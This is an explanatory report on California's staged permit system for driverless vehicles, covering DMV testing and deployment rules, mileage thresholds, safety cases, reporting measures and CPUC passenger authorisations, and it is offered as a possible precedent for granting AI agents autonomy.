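# Staged permits for driverless vehicles as a precedent for AI agent autonomy

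## What a driverless permit allows, and who grants it

A driverless permit is a state's permission for a company to run vehicles on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. California grants these permits in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, who is trained to watch the system and take over when needed. Later it may test without one, and after that it can apply for deployment, which means operation outside a testing programme, by the public or for a fee. Arizona and Texas also allow paid driverless service, but rely much more on the company's own declaration that it meets the rules. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has gone through all of California's stages and now operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

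Under staged permits, a regulator gives a company limited permission, and the company uses its record within those limits to ask for more. The limits may cover who sits in the vehicle, where and how fast it drives, in what weather, and whether anyone pays for the ride. The record can be large. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's roads in the year to 30 November 2025, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The regulator can also tighten the limits. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its vehicles had repeatedly entered active construction zones, as KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reported.

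AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending payments. They raise a similar problem, because someone must decide how much to let them do before they have a track record. Which parts of the driverless permit system could help determine what an agent may do without human approval?

### The levels of automation

California's rules use a scale from SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out its six levels: no driving automation (level 0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5). The important division is between levels 2 and 3. At levels 1 and 2, the system handles part of the driving while a person does the rest and keeps watch. Adaptive cruise control, which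 adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, is a level 1 feature. At levels 3 to 5, the system performs all of what engineers call the dynamic driving task, which includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, but not choosing the destination. SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021) calls levels 1 and 2 driver support systems and levels 3 to 5 automated driving systems.

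Level 3 differs from levels 4 and 5 in who has to respond when the system fails or reaches the edge of the conditions it can handle. At level 3, a person in the driver's seat has to take over when the system asks. California's deployment rules, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, call this person the fallback-ready user. At level 4, the system itself has to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash, so the vehicle doesn't need a fallback-ready user. Level 5 is the same, but without limits on where and when the system can drive. Waymo's robotaxis operate at level 4.

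A level describes what engineers intend a feature to do, not how well the feature does it. SAE International sets no performance requirements, so a level 4 system is still level 4 if it crashes often. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, which may offer features at different levels on the same trip. A regulator can therefore use the scale to decide which rules apply to a vehicle, but needs other evidence to decide whether to let it on the road.

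California's autonomous vehicle rules start at level 3 because that is where the person may stop watching. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, in the version adopted in April 2026, defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can operate "without the active physical control or monitoring by a natural person". A level 2 system falls outside that definition because its driver has to monitor it throughout. The rules still apply when a company puts a safety driver in an autonomous vehicle, because the definition depends on what the vehicle can do. The company's own label does not decide which level a vehicle's features reach, and the DMV may rely on demonstrations, other regulators' reports and press coverage to determine it.

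### The operational design domain

The most useful term in the whole system is the operational design domain, or ODD. It means the areas, road types, speeds, hours and weather for which engineers have designed a driving system. California's first driverless testing permit, which the DMV gave to Waymo in October 2018, is a good example. As Waymo (2018) described it in *A Green Light for Waymo's Driverless Testing in California*, the ODD was:

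- Area: parts of Mountain View, Sunnyvale, Los Altos, Los Altos Hills and Palo Alto
- Road types: city streets, rural roads and highways
- Speed: roads with posted limits of up to 65 miles per hour
- Hours: day and night
- Weather: fog and light rain included

California ties the legal permit to the ODD, which is a property of the vehicle's design. The company names the ODD in its application. For deployment, the California DMV's rules also require it to certify that its vehicles cannot operate in autonomous mode outside the ODD, so the limit is supposed to be built into the vehicle as well as written down. The company must also spread its required test miles throughout the ODD it requests, so testing only on quiet suburban streets should not be enough to get approval for freeways.

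A permit sets the limits on what a company may do, but the company can choose to do much less. In 2018, Waymo had permission to drive on highways but planned to start on city streets in a small territory and expand as it gained confidence. To enlarge its territory, it had to notify the new communities and submit a new request to the DMV.

What a company may do with a deployment permit depends heavily on the operational design domain (ODD) listed with it. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* shows that both Mercedes-Benz and Waymo had deployment permits in March 2025. Mercedes-Benz could use its level 3 system only in daytime, at up to 40 miles per hour, on freeways and highways in four regions and on stretches of two interstates. It could not use the system on flooded roads or in snowstorms, heavy smoke, heavy dust or heavy fog. Waymo could operate in three Bay Area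 counties and a large part of Los Angeles County, at all hours and speeds, in "all rain, fog, and other conditions". A permit to test with a safety driver has no such limits, so a company that holds one may test on any public road in the state.

The DMV's public list gives locations, hours, weather and speed, but has no column for temporary lane closures. Construction closures led to the freeway restriction of November 2026. An ODD can in principle exclude particular traffic or road conditions, but a short public description of one will tend to leave out the rare, temporary situations that cause trouble.

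### The people involved

"Driverless" means the driver's seat is empty, but people still take part in the operation from elsewhere. Their roles are easy to confuse, and the differences affect how independent the vehicle is.

The safety driver, whom the California DMV calls a test driver, sits in the driver's seat, supervises the system continuously and must be able to take over at once. California calls operation with this person in the vehicle "drivered". A fallback-ready user in a level 3 car sits in the same seat but need not supervise the driving, and has to respond only to a request from the system or to an evident failure.

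When a driverless vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, a remote assistant gives it information or advice, such as a revised goal or an alert that it needs to fall back to a safe stop. The vehicle still drives itself, and its automated system remains responsible for avoiding collisions. A remote driver brakes, steers, accelerates or shifts gear in real time over a data connection, and takes over part or all of that responsibility.

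The California DMV's 2017 draft rules, explained in its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, had a single "remote operator", defined as someone outside the vehicle who engages or monitors the technology. The 2026 rules define remote assistants and remote drivers separately. A company that wants to go driverless must now also describe what triggers a call for remote assistance, how fast the staff respond, what they can see, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. These details matter because remote help can make a system look more capable than it is. A vehicle counts as driverless whether it stops for remote advice twice a year or on every trip.

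Passengers have no role in the driving. They may summon a vehicle and enter a destination, and that is all.

### Who decides what

In the United States, the federal government sets standards for vehicles, and the states decide who may operate them on their roads. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, and nobody may sell a vehicle for use on public roads unless its manufacturer certifies that it meets them. A vehicle with an unconventional design may need a federal exemption. When the California DMV reviewed the field in 2017, NHTSA had issued guidance on automated vehicles but no regulations on testing or operating them on public roads, so the states decided whether to allow driverless cars there.

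California's Senate Bill 1298, passed in 2012, directed the DMV to write rules for the safe operation of autonomous vehicles with or without a driver inside. The DMV decides whether a company's vehicles may drive themselves on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies that carry passengers for hire, decides whether the company may offer rides in them.

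A company needs its DMV permit before it can ask the CPUC for permission to carry passengers, as CPUC commissioner Matthew Baker explained in *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision that takes effect only if the commission votes for it. The DMV's concern is safe operation on the road, while the CPUC's concerns include the safety of the people in the vehicle, consumer protection and the company's fitness. A robotaxi company needs both approvals, but a company that delivers only groceries does not need the CPUC's passenger permit. The DMV's new rules of April 2026 did not change the CPUC's requirements, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) pointed out.

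Local officials have narrower powers. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The notice goes to the manufacturer because there is no driver to ticket. Under the rules summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), emergency officials can order a company to clear its vehicles from an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Neither group can withdraw a state permit, but the DMV can. It can also restrict a permit, withdrawing part of it and leaving the rest in force. Restrictions may cover fleet size, location, speed or weather, mostly the same terms the DMV uses when it approves an ODD.

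In 2017, the California DMV considered requiring each driverless vehicle to pass something close to the driving test it gives people. An independent tester would have put the vehicle through a demonstration and certified the result. The DMV held two workshops on the proposal and heard many comments about how hard such a test would be to design. It dropped the plan because it could not formulate pass/fail criteria that all testers would use, so identical vehicles might have received different results from different testers. The department also considered prohibiting driverless testing altogether, but decided against it because the technology was advancing quickly and companies wanted to try it on the road.

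California instead relies on company certifications, required test miles and, since 2026, a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This avoids the need for a single exam that suits every vehicle. But a mileage record covers only the situations the vehicles happened to encounter, while an examiner could choose hard ones.

Once the California DMV has accepted the evidence for one operational design domain, a company can apply for a larger one. The DMV has let Waymo test with a safety driver since 2014, and in November 2025 it approved an expanded deployment area, which Waymo mapped in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission.

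### Timeline, 2012 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | California enacts Senate Bill 1298 | California DMV |
| 2014 | DMV adopts rules for testing with a safety driver | California DMV |
| 2 April 2018 | Deployment rules take effect | California DMV |
| May 2018 | CPUC authorises pilot programmes for passenger service | Baker |
| October 2018 | Waymo receives California's first driverless testing permit | Waymo |
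| November 2020 | CPUC creates its deployment programmes | Baker |
| 10 August 2023 | CPUC adopts resolutions authorising service by Waymo and Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company | Baker |
| 21 November 2025 | DMV approves a larger ODD for Waymo | Waymo |
| 28 April 2026 | DMV announces the adoption of its revised rules | California DMV |
| 18 May 2026 | Waymo vehicles drive into active construction zones | KQED |
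| 1 July 2026 | Police notices of noncompliance begin | Inside Global Tech |
| 4 September 2026 | Commissioner Baker's proposed CPUC decision | Baker |
| 11 November 2026 | Freeway restriction on Waymo takes effect; no report of its lifting by early December | KQED; Paoletto |

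## The California DMV's three permits

A company that wants to put robotaxis into service in California needs three permits from the DMV, each with its own application: one for drivered testing, one for driverless testing and one for deployment. Under the DMV's testing rules, it must also keep its drivered testing permit valid while it holds a driverless testing permit. A carmaker with a level 3 system can go straight from drivered testing to deployment, because its cars always have a person in the driver's seat.

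### How the rules developed

The DMV's 2014 rules covered testing with a safety driver, and its 2018 rules made driverless testing and deployment possible. Under the 2018 rules, a company applying for deployment had to summarise its own testing. According to the deleted passages in a marked-up copy of the DMV's deployment rules, the summary had to include the total autonomous miles on public roads, test tracks and private roads, the test methods, and every collision that had caused injury, death or more than $1,000 of property damage, with its cause and the remedy. The summary requirement set no minimum mileage.

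The 2026 revision added minimum mileages and the safety case, changed the data that companies report, and ended a ban on autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill to keep heavy driverless trucks off the state's roads, and the DMV then worked on rules to allow them, as Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters. The department took comments on its drafts in three rounds between April 2025 and February 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the changes it made, shows that it accepted many of the industry's objections.

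The DMV announced on 28 April 2026 that it had adopted the rules. *USA*, a regulatory notice from the testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland, gives the same day as their effective date. Most of the new testing reports became compulsory 120 days after the effective date, which is 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What starts |
|---|---|
| 28 April | The revised rules, except where they set a later date; companies may apply to test and deploy heavy trucks |
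| 1 July | Police notices of noncompliance; emergency phone lines and orders to clear an area, for vehicles under 10,001 pounds |
| 26 August | Monthly reports from testing on system failures, immobilizations, hard braking and mileage |
| 30 September | First quarterly reports from deployment |

### Drivered testing

Before a company puts its vehicles on a public road, it must test them under controlled conditions that resemble each operational design domain (ODD) it plans to use, and reasonably conclude that they are safe to operate there. The California DMV leaves that judgement to the company. The company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance.

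The application lists every safety driver and every test vehicle, including the version of its driving software. A safety driver must have held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years. Anyone who was at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone does not qualify. Safety drivers also complete the company's training programme, which includes practice in recovering from dangerous situations. The $3,600 fee covers ten vehicles and twenty drivers.

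The DMV has ten business days to tell the company whether its paperwork is complete. It then reviews the contents, with no set deadline, and gives the company a reasonable time to correct any deficiency. The DMV must approve an application that meets the requirements, but it can refuse a permit if it finds the vehicles would pose an unreasonable risk. The permit lasts two years and is renewable.

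The company may then test on any public road in the state. It may carry members of the public, but no one may pay for the ride.

### Driverless testing

To apply for driverless testing, the company must first have driven 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads under its drivered permit. The final version of Article 3.7, the California DMV's testing rules, requires these miles to be driven with a safety driver and spread "throughout the operational design domain". The company reports its mileage along with the past year's collisions, hard braking and system failures, and certifies that its system is level 4 or 5.

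Much of the rest of the application covers what happens when nobody is in the vehicle to help. The company must monitor each vehicle continuously over a communications network with a backup, and explain what the vehicle does if the link fails. It must also describe how the vehicle reaches a safe stop, and how it comes to a controlled halt if that function fails. The company must provide a dedicated phone line for emergency officials, with staff who answer within 30 seconds. Those staff must know where the vehicle is and what is happening around it, and be able to immobilise it. The company must also write a plan that tells firefighters and police how to approach the vehicle, disconnect its power and move it off the road.

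The DMV's requirements for a company's remote staff depend on their role. Each remote driver needs an individual permit and a driving record as good as a safety driver's. Remote assistants need a driver's licence and training for each type of request they handle, but no permit. The DMV dropped a permit requirement for assistants from an earlier draft because they do not drive the vehicle and often change jobs, which would have made individual permits a burden for companies.

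Cities get notice of the tests but can't approve or reject them. The company writes to the local authorities with a list of the public roads it will use, the days and times of testing, the number and types of vehicles, and the ODD, and sends the DMV a copy.

The fee is again $3,600, for up to ten vehicles, and the permit lasts two years. If the DMV approves a change to the ODD during that time, the two years start again.

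### Deployment

To deploy a vehicle that drives with nobody at the wheel, the company needs another 50,000 autonomous miles, this time under its driverless testing permit. The California DMV's deployment rules also require it to certify that its vehicles meet current industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks, that they are designed to obey traffic law except where safety requires otherwise, and that they record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The company must also declare that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads.

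The DMV has 30 business days to tell the company if the application is incomplete. Once the application is complete, the DMV has another 30 business days to ask for corrections. An application expires if it is still deficient a year after the company submitted it. The DMV cannot approve a vehicle that needs no driver until 30 days after giving public notice of the application.

To approve deployment, the DMV must be satisfied from the company's information and certifications that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". This standard is more demanding than the one for testing, because the company has to persuade the DMV with its test results, whereas the DMV must approve a complete testing application unless it has grounds to refuse. The rules do not define an unreasonable risk. They set no maximum crash rate and no comparison with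 human drivers, so two reviewers could read the same file and disagree.

A deployment permit stays valid until the company gives it up or the DMV suspends or revokes it. A testing company must file a description of its safety case at least every two years to renew its permits, while a company in full commercial service files a new one only when it wants to widen its permit or the DMV asks for one.

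### The mileage conditions

The required mileage depends on the type of vehicle. In the table, a truck is an autonomous vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more that mainly carries goods, and a low-speed vehicle has a top speed above 20 and up to 25 miles per hour. All the required miles must be driven autonomously on public roads.

| Vehicle | Before driverless testing | Before driverless deployment | To widen a permit |
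|---|---|---|---|
| Light-duty | 50,000 with a safety driver | 50,000 driverless | 25,000 |
| Truck | 500,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 driverless, on top of the 500,000 with a safety driver | 250,000 |
| Truck miles that may come from other states | Up to 400,000 | Up to 400,000 per phase | Up to 200,000 |
| Low-speed | 10,000 with a safety driver | 10,000 driverless | 10,000 |

A level 3 car needs 50,000 miles with a safety driver before deployment. A company must drive the required miles with a safety driver to expand a driverless testing permit, but can drive them under either testing permit to expand a deployment permit.

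Only truck companies can count miles from other states. They must give the DMV the same reports it requires for testing in California, and the driving conditions must be the same or comparable. Conditions are comparable if the road type, speed, lane use, climate, signs and road markings are similar enough to show that the truck could operate safely in California. Truck companies must still drive at least 100,000 miles in California in each phase. A light-duty robotaxi company with millions of miles in Phoenix still needs its 50,000 miles in California.

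The DMV also limits where trucks may drive themselves without a safety driver. They must keep to routes that are legal for their size and weight. They may use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less only when driving directly between places such as depots, shippers' facilities and fuel stations. The department wanted to keep them out of residential neighbourhoods and school zones. It does not allow autonomous vehicles to carry oversize loads, bulk liquids or household removals at all.

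These totals are a weak guide to the mix of driving. A company has to spread its miles throughout the ODD, but the rules don't set a minimum for each road type, time of day or kind of weather, or for the added area when a company widens its ODD. 50,000 miles is also far too little driving to measure how often a system causes rare, serious crashes. The minimum mainly ensures that the company has some experience of the roads before the DMV reads the rest of its application.

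### The safety case

The California DMV requires a description of the company's safety case with every application for a new testing permit and every renewal. The same applies to deployment applications and to most widenings. The description must cover five areas. The rules define only one of them, cybersecurity, but in ordinary engineering use the five mean roughly this:

- **Functional safety:** the danger from faults, such as a brake controller that stops responding.
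- **Safety of the intended function:** the danger when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough, as when a sensor mistakes a white lorry for the sky.
- **Artificial intelligence safety:** risks particular to machine learning, such as poor performance on scenes unlike the training data.
- **Cybersecurity:** protection against people who try to interfere with the vehicle or its communications.
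- **Operational safety:** how the company runs its fleet, including maintenance, staff training and its response to incidents.

The rules also list 14 elements that the description should contain, from the system's design to the company's procedures after a crash. Four apply only to driverless testing and deployment: the ODD, remote operations, first responders, and misuse by passengers or owners. The company can leave out an element that doesn't apply if it explains why. For the testing element, the DMV suggests that the company explain how its methods deal with dangerous situations it already knows about and those it has not yet discovered. The undiscovered ones are harder to address because nobody can write a test for a situation they haven't thought of, and a company that describes how it looks for them still can't show that it has found them all.

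The DMV asks a company to explain how its evidence supports the argument, but not to submit all of that evidence. An earlier draft required a "completed" safety case, and companies objected. The DMV agreed that the full evidence could be too technical and too long, and that a company has to keep refining a safety case for as long as the system is in use. Each company states which standards and methods it used. The DMV does not prescribe a technical standard, because no single standard covers automated driving. It may send the company's description to outside experts, who have to keep it confidential.

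This makes the review manageable, but it also means that the DMV mostly reads the company's own account of its evidence. A reviewer can learn from that account, for example, that the company tested its vehicles at railway crossings and how it judged the results. It is hard to tell whether the test data support that judgement without seeing them. The DMV can ask for more information, so the quality of the review depends heavily on whether its staff know what to ask for. Outsiders see less than the DMV does, because companies can redact trade secrets from the version that the public may request.

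### The data that companies report

The operational data give the DMV something more concrete to compare with the safety case. The California DMV uses four main measures besides mileage:

- **Collisions.** The company sends the DMV the crash reports that it files with NHTSA. If the federal government drops its reporting order, California will go on requiring the same reports.
- **Hard braking.** This means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), at a rate of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more. The company reports what the system braked for, including cases where it recognised no object at all.
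- **System failures.** These are malfunctions that stop the automated system from driving reliably and lead the safety driver to take over. The company gives the time, place and cause of each one in plain language.
- **Immobilizations.** A driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and cannot go on until someone retrieves it or a human drives it, either on the spot or remotely. The report gives the length of the stop and whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks.

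The California DMV requires different reports under different permits. Companies report system failures for drivered testing and level 3 cars, where a person is there to take over, and immobilizations for vehicles without such a person. Testing companies report monthly, while companies in deployment report mileage and either immobilizations or system failures every quarter. The deployment rules don't require regular reports of hard braking, although a first application for deployment must include the past year's braking events. The DMV therefore gets this early sign of trouble during testing, but not routinely from commercial service, where a successful company does most of its driving.

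None of the reports count ordinary requests for remote advice either. A vehicle that requests help from a remote assistant and then drives on is not counted as immobilized under the DMV's definition, so a fleet could depend heavily on its assistants and still report few immobilizations.

### Why disengagement reports ended

Until the 2026 revision, testing companies reported disengagements, meaning every time the vehicle left autonomous mode. The count included routine and precautionary takeovers, so a safety driver who took control near a school just to be careful added to the total, as a software crash did.

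The industry unanimously opposed expanding these reports and argued that other measures were more closely connected to safety. The California DMV accepted this argument, concluded that disengagements did not give meaningful insight into safety, and replaced them with system failures for drivered testing and immobilizations for driverless testing.

The DMV had a good reason for the change, because a cautious company could look worse than a reckless one under the old measure. But the new measure gives the company more discretion. Suppose a safety driver takes over because the vehicle is heading into a lane that workers have just closed with cones. The company had to report this under the old rules, but now it first has to decide whether the system malfunctioned or was working in a degraded state. If every component worked as designed, the company might conclude it had no failure to report.

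The DMV closed one loophole by requiring companies to report a system failure even if their simulations predict that the vehicle would have avoided a crash without the safety driver. It can also ask for sensor data from up to 30 seconds before a failure, but only once it knows that the failure happened.

### Staying inside the ODD

The California DMV's deployment rules require a company to certify that it has designed its vehicles so that they cannot drive themselves outside the ODD named in its application. The marked-up version of the rules shows that the certification used to refer to "areas" outside the ODD. Without that word, the certification covers weather, hours and road types as clearly as places.

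Limits on location and hours are easy to build in, because software can use the vehicle's position and clock to block a trip that would cross a boundary or run past permitted hours. Fog and temporary road closures are harder, because the vehicle has to detect them while it is driving. If it fails to recognise a construction zone, it cannot detect that it has left its ODD.

Under the DMV's rules, the company must also explain what the vehicle does if it ends up outside its operational design domain (ODD), such as handing control to a driver, pulling out of the traffic lanes and stopping, or continuing to somewhere safer. The certification covers the vehicle's design and doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will always stay within its ODD. The driverless testing rules don't contain the same certification. A testing company instead lists the conditions in which its vehicles cannot drive reliably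 and explains how they leave autonomous mode safely.

The 2026 revision also changed the examples of conditions a company should disclose in a deployment application. The old list included snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones, while the new one refers more broadly to bad weather, traffic, road characteristics and "other known domain constraints". A company that knows its vehicles have trouble with construction zones still has to disclose this, but the examples no longer mention them. The change cannot explain all of Waymo's later difficulties, since the DMV approved the company's expanded area in November 2025, under the older wording.

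### Which changes need approval

Once a company has a deployment permit, section 228.12 of the California DMV's rules lists the changes that need an amended application:

- a different SAE level
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour above the approved one
- a new geographic area
- different days or hours
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as a bar on driving in heavy fog
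- a new make or model of vehicle

The company cannot put any of these into service until the DMV approves the amendment, which costs $3,275. The list for driverless testing is almost the same, but the amendment fee is $70.

Software updates are not on the list, so an update needs approval only if it changes what the vehicle can do. If new software lets the vehicle drive on freeways for the first time, the company needs approval because it is adding a road type. If the company replaces the software that plans every turn and lane change but keeps the same ODD, it doesn't need to apply. The same section does require the company to tell the DMV within ten business days if its contact telephone number changes.

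There are good reasons not to require approval for every update. Companies fix faults through software, and a review could leave a known fault on the road for weeks. The DMV requires companies to certify that they will update their systems when safety calls for it. It can also suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys undisclosed autonomous functions. But a major update can change how a vehicle behaves on every street it already uses, and the company may have earned its permit with miles driven on software it has since replaced.

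An earlier draft of the testing rules would have covered some of these changes by requiring companies to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material modification to its core elements. Companies objected that it was unclear what counted as material and that constant filings would be a burden, and the California DMV removed the requirement. The DMV can still request the current description.

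A company in deployment can expand from 100 vehicles of an approved model to 1,000 without amending its permit, although the DMV can order it to reduce its fleet if something goes wrong. Growth matters for safety even when each vehicle drives as well as before, because a fault that strands one car in a hundred, a nuisance in a small fleet, can block a city's streets in a large one.

### A worked example

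Take a robotaxi firm with a level 4 system in an ordinary car and no earlier history in California. It wants to serve one city and then add another. Its minimum path through the California DMV's rules looks like this:

1. It tests the cars on a closed course, trains its safety drivers, and gets a drivered testing permit for $3,600.
2. It drives 50,000 autonomous miles with safety drivers throughout the ODD it wants in the first city.
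3. It gets a driverless testing permit for another $3,600.
4. It drives 50,000 miles in the same ODD with nobody at the wheel.
5. It applies for deployment for $3,275 and waits for at least the 30 days of public notice.

If the firm has ten cars and each covers 100 autonomous miles a day, each 50,000-mile requirement takes 50 days. Getting all three permits then takes 100 days of driving, plus the time for three DMV reviews. The firm also needs permission from the CPUC to carry paying passengers.

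Expanding to the second city is much quicker. The drivered permit already covers every public road in the state, so the firm can start testing there at once. It must drive 25,000 test miles throughout the enlarged ODD, which takes the same ten cars 25 days. It then files an updated safety case, which it may support with road tests or computer simulation, pays another $3,275 and waits for a new public notice.

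The firm doesn't have to test without a safety driver in the second city before it offers driverless service there, because miles under either testing permit count towards the 25,000. The DMV can ask for more information and could refuse the amendment if it isn't satisfied. Skipping driverless testing makes some sense, since the firm has already shown that its cars can operate alone and mainly has to learn new streets. But cars with safety drivers produce no immobilization reports, so if the firm skips this testing, the DMV will have no record of how often its driverless cars get stuck in the new city until they are in service.

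## The CPUC's separate permission to carry passengers

The CPUC regulates robotaxi companies as charter-party carriers, the legal class that also covers services such as Uber Black. Besides its DMV permit, a company needs a carrier's permit, renewed every three years, and one of four authorisations to carry passengers in autonomous vehicles.

### The four authorisations

The CPUC created two pilot programmes in May 2018 with Decision 18-05-043. It added two deployment programmes in November 2020 with Decision 20-11-046, *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service*. Each authorisation depends on a DMV permit, according to the *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules*, which set out the questions for the CPUC's current review.

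| Authorisation | DMV permit needed | Fares | Airport trips under the existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Drivered testing | No | With the airport's consent |
| Driverless pilot | Driverless testing | No | No |
| Drivered deployment | Deployment | Yes | With the airport's consent |
| Driverless deployment | Deployment | Yes | With the airport's consent |

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has used the driverless pilot to carry passengers on a limited scale in vehicles without steering wheels.

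New entrants must also provide a 30-day attestation, a statement that their vehicles have driven on California's roads for 30 days since the DMV granted the permit. The CPUC introduced this requirement in 2018 so that a fleet would have some local experience before it took on passengers. The requirement is modest, because the attestation doesn't cover how well the vehicles drove and the DMV's 2026 mileage conditions will usually take longer to meet.

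### The Passenger Safety Plan

Taxi drivers do more than drive. They notice when a passenger is ill, help someone who can't see find the door, and deal with a stranger who blocks the car. A company that wants to charge for driverless rides has to explain in a Passenger Safety Plan how it will manage without them. The plan must cover at least:

- the risks of riding without a driver and, if strangers will share a vehicle, the risk of assault or harassment
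- unsafe situations inside or outside the vehicle, such as a hostile person
- how passengers learn about the vehicle, find the right one, and get in and out safely
- how they contact the company during a ride and get a prompt, full answer
- how the company handles comments and complaints
- how all these measures work for passengers with disabilities

According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), Waymo's 2026 plan lets riders sound the horn to find their car and use an on-screen prompt to say they need urgent help. Support staff can send a replacement car if a trip is interrupted.

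The plan doesn't have to show that the car drives well, because the CPUC leaves that to the DMV. The CPUC also leaves much to the company, and in 2025 it had no rules specific to the support agents who talk to passengers. These agents may not be the same people as the remote assistants who advise the vehicle. The CPUC asked whether it should set standards for the support agents' training, staffing levels and response times.

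Companies must also send the CPUC data about their service. The data required by the 2020 decision included when and where electric vehicles charge, which Streetsblog SF's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020) welcomed as a way to understand the fleets' energy use. In November 2024 the CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* expanded the reports for both pilots and deployments, adopting a modified version of a May 2023 staff proposal. The commissioners approved Waymo's paid driverless service after that proposal, but 15 months before they adopted the expanded requirements.

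### When the commissioners decide and when staff decide

A company applies for driverless deployment with a Tier 3 advice letter. CPUC staff review the letter and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote on it. After they approve the service, the company files a Tier 2 letter for any change that would "materially affect the approaches" in its Passenger Safety Plan. Staff can approve that letter themselves.

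When staff review a Tier 2 letter, they check only whether the request falls within what the law or the commission has already authorised. Anyone may protest within 20 days, for example because the letter contains a serious error or omission, or because the request would break the law or a commission order. But if the company is following rules the commission has already set, protesters can't object to the policy behind those rules.

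Staff often suspend an advice letter to give themselves more time. The CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* explains that a suspension does not affect the company's existing authority, so its current service continues.

The 2020 decision did not define "materially". When the commission approved Cruise's first paid driverless service, it said that any change in hours, area, road type, speed range or weather would require an updated plan and a Tier 2 letter. By 2025 its staff had begun to doubt this requirement. They compared Waymo's original plan with the one for its expansion into Los Angeles and more of the Bay Area, and found only small differences.

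The CPUC could conclude from that finding that a new area doesn't need another review, since the company will treat its passengers in much the same way there. Or it could conclude that the safety plan is the wrong document for judging an expansion. If a plan for San Francisco needs few changes for Los Angeles, staff won't learn much about the company's readiness there by reading it again.

The division between commissioners and staff is also less strict than the tiers suggest. In December 2022 Cruise filed a Tier 2 letter for a much larger area and longer hours. Staff referred it to the commissioners because of the size of the expansion, the more complex driving and the controversy. Staff approved Waymo's first expansion in 2024, but opponents asked for a review and the commissioners voted to uphold the approval. Staff also approved Waymo's next two expansions, in 2025 and 2026.

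### San Francisco's court challenge

San Francisco objected to this system before Waymo had its first approval. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's buses and manages its streets, and the county's transportation authority jointly asked the CPUC to reconsider its 2020 decision (*Application of San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*). The CPUC modified the decision in 2021 but kept the deployment programmes.

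The dispute became more serious after the commissioners approved Waymo's Tier 3 letter in August 2023. In a filing against that approval, the SFMTA said that the CPUC had evidence of more than 50 incidents in which driverless vehicles ran over fire hoses, entered active emergency scenes or otherwise obstructed first responders. Vehicles had also blocked public transport by stopping unexpectedly in unsafe places. The city complained that the commissioners had checked Waymo's application against the minimum requirements of 2020 without asking whether these were still enough. They also had not required Waymo to track or report these incidents.

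The figure of 50 covers driverless vehicles in general, and without the number of trips or miles it doesn't show how often they got in the way. The city's complaint didn't depend on a precise rate, because it was about whether the commissioners should consider new evidence of harm when they decide on an application, or only whether the applicant meets the existing requirements.

In *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission* (2025), the California Court of Appeal left Waymo's authorisation in place despite San Francisco's challenge. The CPUC now cites the case when it says its approval survived the challenge. A city that thinks the requirements are too weak can still ask the commission to change them in a rulemaking, a proceeding that sets policy for every company, or ask the legislature to change the law.

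Both routes are slow. In its 2020 decision, the CPUC promised a rulemaking to evaluate the companies' data and revise the rules, but it did not open that rulemaking until August 2025, almost five years later.

### San Diego's protests

The same disagreement came up in San Diego in 2026, this time over a Tier 2 letter. On 28 January Waymo asked to extend its paid driverless service to more of Northern and Southern California. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, and its Taxicab Advisory Committee both filed protests.

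MTS made three arguments, which the CPUC summarised in its reply:

1. Waymo's vehicles could shut down and block streets or trolley tracks. MTS gave the San Francisco power outage of December 2025 as an example.
2. The service would harm the taxi industry.
3. Cities and counties should have a say in whether driverless passenger service comes to their communities.

The taxi committee added that taxis already face more local oversight than ride-hailing companies do. It argued that a driverless service with no local regulation would widen this gap and put more drivers out of work.

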